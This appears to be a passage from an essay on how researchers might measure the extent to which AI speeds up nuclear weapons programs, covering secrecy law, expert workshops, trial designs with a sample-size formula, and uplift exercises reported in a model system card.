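Secrecy law is one obstacle. The US Atomic Energy Act can make information about weapon design secret even if the person who produced it used only public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute.

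A researcher who got a model to produce a credible design could face the same problem. A study in which the model failed would probably be much easier to publish than one in which it succeeded, so published experiments could make AI look less dangerous than it is. The law also has a good reason behind it, since a detailed account of a successful test might help the weapons programs that the researchers were worried about.

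Few people have the expertise to run such a test. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones. They suggest this may be because progress seems to require extensive nuclear expertise and access to classified information.

They focus on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities because experts can discuss these without going into how weapons work. In 2025, they brought AI developers and nuclear security specialists together to discuss both, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This is a sensible way to study terrorism, but it leaves out governments that produce their own nuclear material.

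Even on this narrower subject, some of the experts Case Lackner and Kara consulted were unsure how much the newest models added. The main worry was that models could find weak points by combining large amounts of public information, but older software can also sift through a lot of data.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described a similar gap, with policymakers often knowing too little about current models to write precise rules and AI developers often knowing too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave there. The Federation proposed a special testing program for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering reliability, resistance to deliberate attacks and how well people and AI work together. Such tests would mainly show whether a nuclear-armed state could depend on its AI. A system can fail them and still be useful for research,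 where scientists have time to catch its mistakes.

Past programs are also too few and too different from one another to serve as a comparison group. If a government built a bomb in six years with AI, outsiders could not tell, and the government itself might not know, whether it would otherwise have taken seven years or ten.

A state may use a private model trained on private data, which outsiders cannot test. Models also improve before researchers can finish long trials, which already weakened the biology trial with novices and would be a bigger problem for a multi-year study of engineers.

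*AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, sets out a research agenda based on five workshops with specialists in AI safety and in deterring the use of such weapons. It states that AI could improve detection and crisis response, but could also help states and other groups gain more sophisticated weapons capabilities. Its priorities include understanding better how AI and these weapons interact, and finding better ways to assess the risk.

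In April 2026, five workshops of specialists led to a list of research priorities rather than an estimate of the danger. Hersman and colleagues wrote mainly for American defense planners, and their list also covers deterrence and crisis management. Completing all the research on it would not necessarily show how much time AI saves a weapons program.

### What researchers could still measure

Researchers could learn a fair amount from harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. They could randomly assign teams of experienced engineers to work with or without AI and time them as they repaired an industrial control system or wrote a simulation of an ordinary machine. For the simulation, researchers could hold back the results of a real experiment and check how well each team predicted them. This would test whether AI helps people get correct answers or only produces plausible ones sooner.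 Asking the teams how confident they were would show whether AI makes them overconfident.

A trial like this would estimate *k*, the factor by which AI speeds up a task. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of teams needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (σ / ln k)²

Here σ is the variation in finishing times between teams, measured on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual significance level. If σ is 0.5, a fairly slow team takes about 1.6 times as long as a typical one. The trial would then need about 9 teams in each group to detect a doubling of speed, 25 for a speedup of 1.5 times and 80 for 1.25 times.

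Few sponsors would pay 160 teams of engineers for months of work, so a realistic trial could miss a speedup of 1.25 times. If AI sped up half of a ten-year program's critical path by that much, the state would have its weapon a year earlier.

Smaller exercises can still be informative. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic and a partner gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with a specialist in using language models. Two teams had plant disease experts, and three had general microbiologists.

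The expert teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts. The best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise for this task, though the experts noticed some technical problems that the model missed.

A similar exercise with engineers could test whether AI lets a program manage without a rare specialist, which Allison and Herzog expect and Bajema and Zarka doubt. It should include teams without AI, which Anthropic's exercise lacked. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge this, as some participants in the biology trial with novices probably did.

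Expert ratings have the same weakness. Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help with chemical and biological weapons on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the chemistry specialists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The NNSA could cheaply collect such ratings for nuclear work in its secure setting, but it would need many raters and an objective measure to check the ratings against.

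Other trials could address secrecy. Two groups of analysts, one with AI and one without, could search commercial satellite images and trade records for an ordinary industrial plant. Comparing their results would provide a measurement for one part of Allison and Herzog's model, the ability to detect, but would not show how well a determined government could use AI to hide a weapons program.

All these substitutes would leave out much of what makes a weapons program difficult. Civilian teams would not have to work in secret or coordinate with many other teams for years. The trials also would not estimate *s*, the share of the critical path that AI can speed up.

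The weapons laboratories could run a more realistic trial by choosing at random which groups get AI tools first and recording how long similar tasks take each group. They could keep the tasks secret and publish only the average speedup. That would give outsiders their first measurement from actual weapons work, although a new program might not get the same speedup.
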